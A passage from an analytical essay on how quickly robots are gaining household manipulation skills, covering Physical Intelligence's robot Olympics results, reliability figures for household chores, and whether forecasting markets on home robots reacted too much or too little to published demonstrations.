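| Laundry | Folding an inside-out T-shirt (bronze); turning a sock inside out (silver) | Hanging an inside-out dress shirt (gold), because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
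| Tools | Cleaning a window (bronze); making a peanut butter sandwich (silver); using a key (gold) | |
| Fingertips | Using a dog poop bag (silver) | Peeling an orange by hand (gold) |
| Wet work | Wiping a counter (bronze); cleaning peanut butter off the fingers (silver); washing a greasy pan (gold) | |

That makes ten tasks. The eleventh is probably the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence doesn't count this, because tools were against the rules. There were smaller departures too. The company used a fixed robot instead of a mobile one for some tasks, and the robot picked up the key from a table, whereas in Holson's version a person handed it over.

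The average success rate was 52%. The 48% failure rate is nearly ten times what the household market allows, though Physical Intelligence notes that it didn't do everything it could to make the robots reliable. An ordinary vision-language model trained on the same tasks, but without the earlier robot training, never succeeded. It completed 9% of a task on average, compared with 72% for the π0.6 version.

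GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that by 10 April a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had completed the remaining gold task in the fingertips event, peeling an orange by hand. It was 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had been with a tool, and also 25% faster with the key and 30% faster with the sock. The report gives times but no success rates.

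In the interview, Holson describes expecting some bronze tasks to be done within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the most difficult after a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence did most of the tasks in about three months. This surprised Holson, but the article's introduction overstates the surprise by stating that Holson expected the challenges to take years.

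Holson was most wrong about touch. Holson expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company's robots used only cameras. A wrist camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model apparently learns to estimate force from that.

### How close is the model car?

Robots have made progress on the individual movements needed to assemble the Ferrari. Rivière and Denain cite a paper in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each time. ByteDance's robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time.

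The kit needs many such movements in a row, including pushing about 25 fuel-line ends into place. At 83% per end, with no second tries, the chance of getting them all right is 0.83²⁵, or about 1%. At 99%, the rate CATL reports for flexible cables on its battery line, the chance is about 78%. A robot that could correct its mistakes would have much better odds, as it would with the kit as a whole.

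Long sequences are another obstacle. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, but the Ferrari would take a person 19 hours or more. π0.7 takes in at most six past camera frames, one second apart, and relies on a planning model to keep track of earlier steps. That may be enough for making coffee, but the car takes roughly 800 steps, and a robot building it has to keep a record of which of several similar screws it used an hour ago.

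No robot in these experiments worked from a printed manual. π0.7 takes short written instructions, and can also use a picture, generated by an image model, of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A general AI model could read the manual and pass on the steps, but the AI company Anthropic found that a VLA supervised by a general model did worse than the VLA alone. The best recent supervisors have closed most of that gap, and the strongest ones gave a net improvement on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself. Assembling the Ferrari is surely such a task, so the result is mildly encouraging.

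Furniture assembly is probably the nearest comparison, because it also combines varied parts, tools and a long plan. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain put it in their lowest category, meaning that robots had demonstrated only fragments of it.

### Chores with at most 5% failures

Rivière and Denain rate tasks on a five-level scale. The lowest level is "early research stage". The second, "significant limits in lab", is for skills that robots have shown only under severe constraints. The third, "validated in lab", is for tasks where robots have shown most of the abilities with reasonable reliability. The top two are for pilot and full commercial use. They rate no household task above "validated in lab".

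| Heading in Manifold's market | Rating, February 2026 | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items such as jeans with 75% |
| Dishes and kitchen cleaning | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, but not with small cutlery; wiped counters |
| Cooking | Early research stage | Made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, but no pasta or salad |
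| Plants | Significant limits in lab | Watered plants, with spills on the leaves and floor |
| Pets | No rating | |

On a strict reading of the market's rules, a robot would have to cook or look after pets, and robots will probably take years longer to manage either than to manage laundry. Even at laundry, Physical Intelligence's robot was too slow. It took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and the rules allow five times as long.

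A robot doing one narrow task can already stay under the 5% limit. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4% success rate. This is one of the few household results with a sample large enough to establish the failure rate, but it applies only to identical napkins on a table.

π0.7 filled some of the gaps within about two months of this assessment. Rivière and Denain had found no robot that could take a bag out of an indoor bin, and π0.7 replaced a bin bag from start to finish. They had also noted that people peeled and cut the ingredients for one of the leading cooking robots, and π0.7 peeled vegetables and sliced a courgette. Neither result was in a customer's home over weeks, which is closer to what the market's creator would want to see.

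The average household task remained difficult. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites the 88% failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of AI. This doesn't contradict the 95% success rate on T-shirts, because Physical Intelligence chose that task and trained for it, whereas a household robot will have to do whatever its owner needs.

### Learning from video

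Whether robots can already learn from video depends on who is teaching them. Developers do train robots on video. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models got better at learning from recordings of people as the models grew, and π0.7's training data include video filmed from a person's point of view. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) describes an October 2026 model from the video company Runway that learns mostly from footage shot by an onlooker.

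None of these releases demonstrated a robot doing a new chore after its owner showed it a clip. The closest was the coaching of π0.7, in which the robot learned from spoken steps. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offered a service that lets customers upload their own data and train the company's latest models on it. The company promises that this takes less data than before, but it still requires a developer.

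The word "video" is also easy to misunderstand. Holson says one can "throw more video demonstrations" at a task until the robot learns it, but then explains that a person operates the robot through the task hundreds of times. Unlike a film of someone cooking, those recordings contain the robot's own movements. Metaculus members who raised their forecasts for the $20,000 robot in 2026 were right that video had become more useful. How much that should affect the forecast depends on whether Metaculus would accept a robot whose manufacturer does the training.

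### The argument that forecasters reacted too little

The best argument that forecasters under-reacted is how sharply Holson, a specialist in the field, revised his estimate. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. No median on a household or manipulation question moved earlier by close to nine years. The LEGO forecast moved earlier by about half a year during 2025, after correcting for dates that had passed. The household market fell by ten points more than time drift can explain in the year that π0.5 tidied unfamiliar bedrooms.

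Evidence also suggests that the gains come from general training rather than task-specific tricks. Besides the Olympics comparison, Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute test with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a pretrained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. If broad training keeps working, robots that improve at one chore should improve at others too, and forecasters who wait for evidence on each chore separately will update too late.

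Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes a version of this argument in Asterisk. Cotra expects physical tasks to follow the pattern of language models, which learned to code, write essays and converse at around the same time from one broad body of data.

But Holson's new estimate doesn't show that the forecasts were too pessimistic. Holson's minimum of six years from 2026 gives 2032. Metaculus already had a median of August 2032 for a general household robot in autumn 2025, before the Olympics results, and Manifold's traders gave one a 49% chance before 2030. Holson may have meant a product on sale, which is more than either question requires, but the forecasters still had less to revise than Holson did.

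The last available price for the household market is from 16 December 2025, six days before Physical Intelligence published its results, so nobody can check how traders responded to the results.

### The argument for discounting demonstrations

A published video is weak evidence of reliability because the company chooses which attempt to publish. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

odds after = odds before × P(video | reliable robot) / P(video | unreliable robot)

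Suppose a reliable robot succeeds 95% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time, and the company films ten attempts and publishes one that worked. The reliable robot is almost certain to produce such a video, but the unreliable one has an 89% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, so a forecaster who gave the robot a 50% chance of being reliable should move to 53%. An uncut recording of ten successes in a row would be far more informative, because the unreliable robot has about a one in ten million chance of producing it.

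By the same calculation, a robot that can't do a task at all will never produce a video of success, however many attempts the company films. A single clip can therefore refute someone who thought a robot relying on cameras alone could never turn a key, which is roughly what happened to Holson. Selected demonstrations should move forecasts on questions that one success can settle, such as the model-car clause, but barely move the household market, which requires 95%.

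Published rankings don't solve the problem either. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that testing on real robots is expensive, and that some teams that volunteered to judge rival models for the RoboArena ranking often didn't complete their assigned evaluations.

The history of other robots supports caution. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were on the road in 2009 but the public, Holson included, couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra's opponent in Asterisk, says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases ten years ago and that nobody could predict how long the last fraction of a per cent would take. Six years ago, Lee also visited a company with working delivery robots and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Holson sees the same difficulty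 in the Olympics robots, which might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Each step towards generality seems to need about ten times as much data.

Commercial results by late 2026 were in line with this. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to experts, humanoids were still used mostly for demonstrations, performances and research. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "real-world robotic applications are not easy". Investors discussing that valuation evidently expect commercial results to improve.

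If forecasters over-reacted, they most likely did so in the household market in January 2025, when the price was 67%. The best published evidence at the time was π0's evaluation, which had ten attempts per task and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. The later fall in price looks more like a correction than a sign that forecasters failed to notice π0.5.

The discount seems right for the household market and less so for questions about whether a robot can do something once. The main uncertainty is how long it will take to get from 52% to 95% success in a home the robot has never seen. Rivière and Denain don't say that the 95% on T-shirts was achieved in unfamiliar homes, and they give no success rate for the 50 new items that π0.6 folded in one such home. Waymo's example suggests that closing the gap could take more than a decade.

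### Few resolved questions bear on this

None of the questions about robots' manual skills had resolved as of their last surviving copies. The 95% forecast on Chinese mass production was probably correct, but that question was about manufacturing rather than what the robots could do.

Two results on AI in general, neither of them about robots, point in opposite directions. The Metaculus members who tried to predict what date the top forecasters would give in 2022 for general AI guessed about five years too late, so they underestimated how far opinion would move. The analysis of 259 AI questions found weak evidence of too much optimism about progress.

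Manifold's coffee-making market has the earliest deadline among the skill questions, the end of 2028, and a single good demonstration could settle it sooner.
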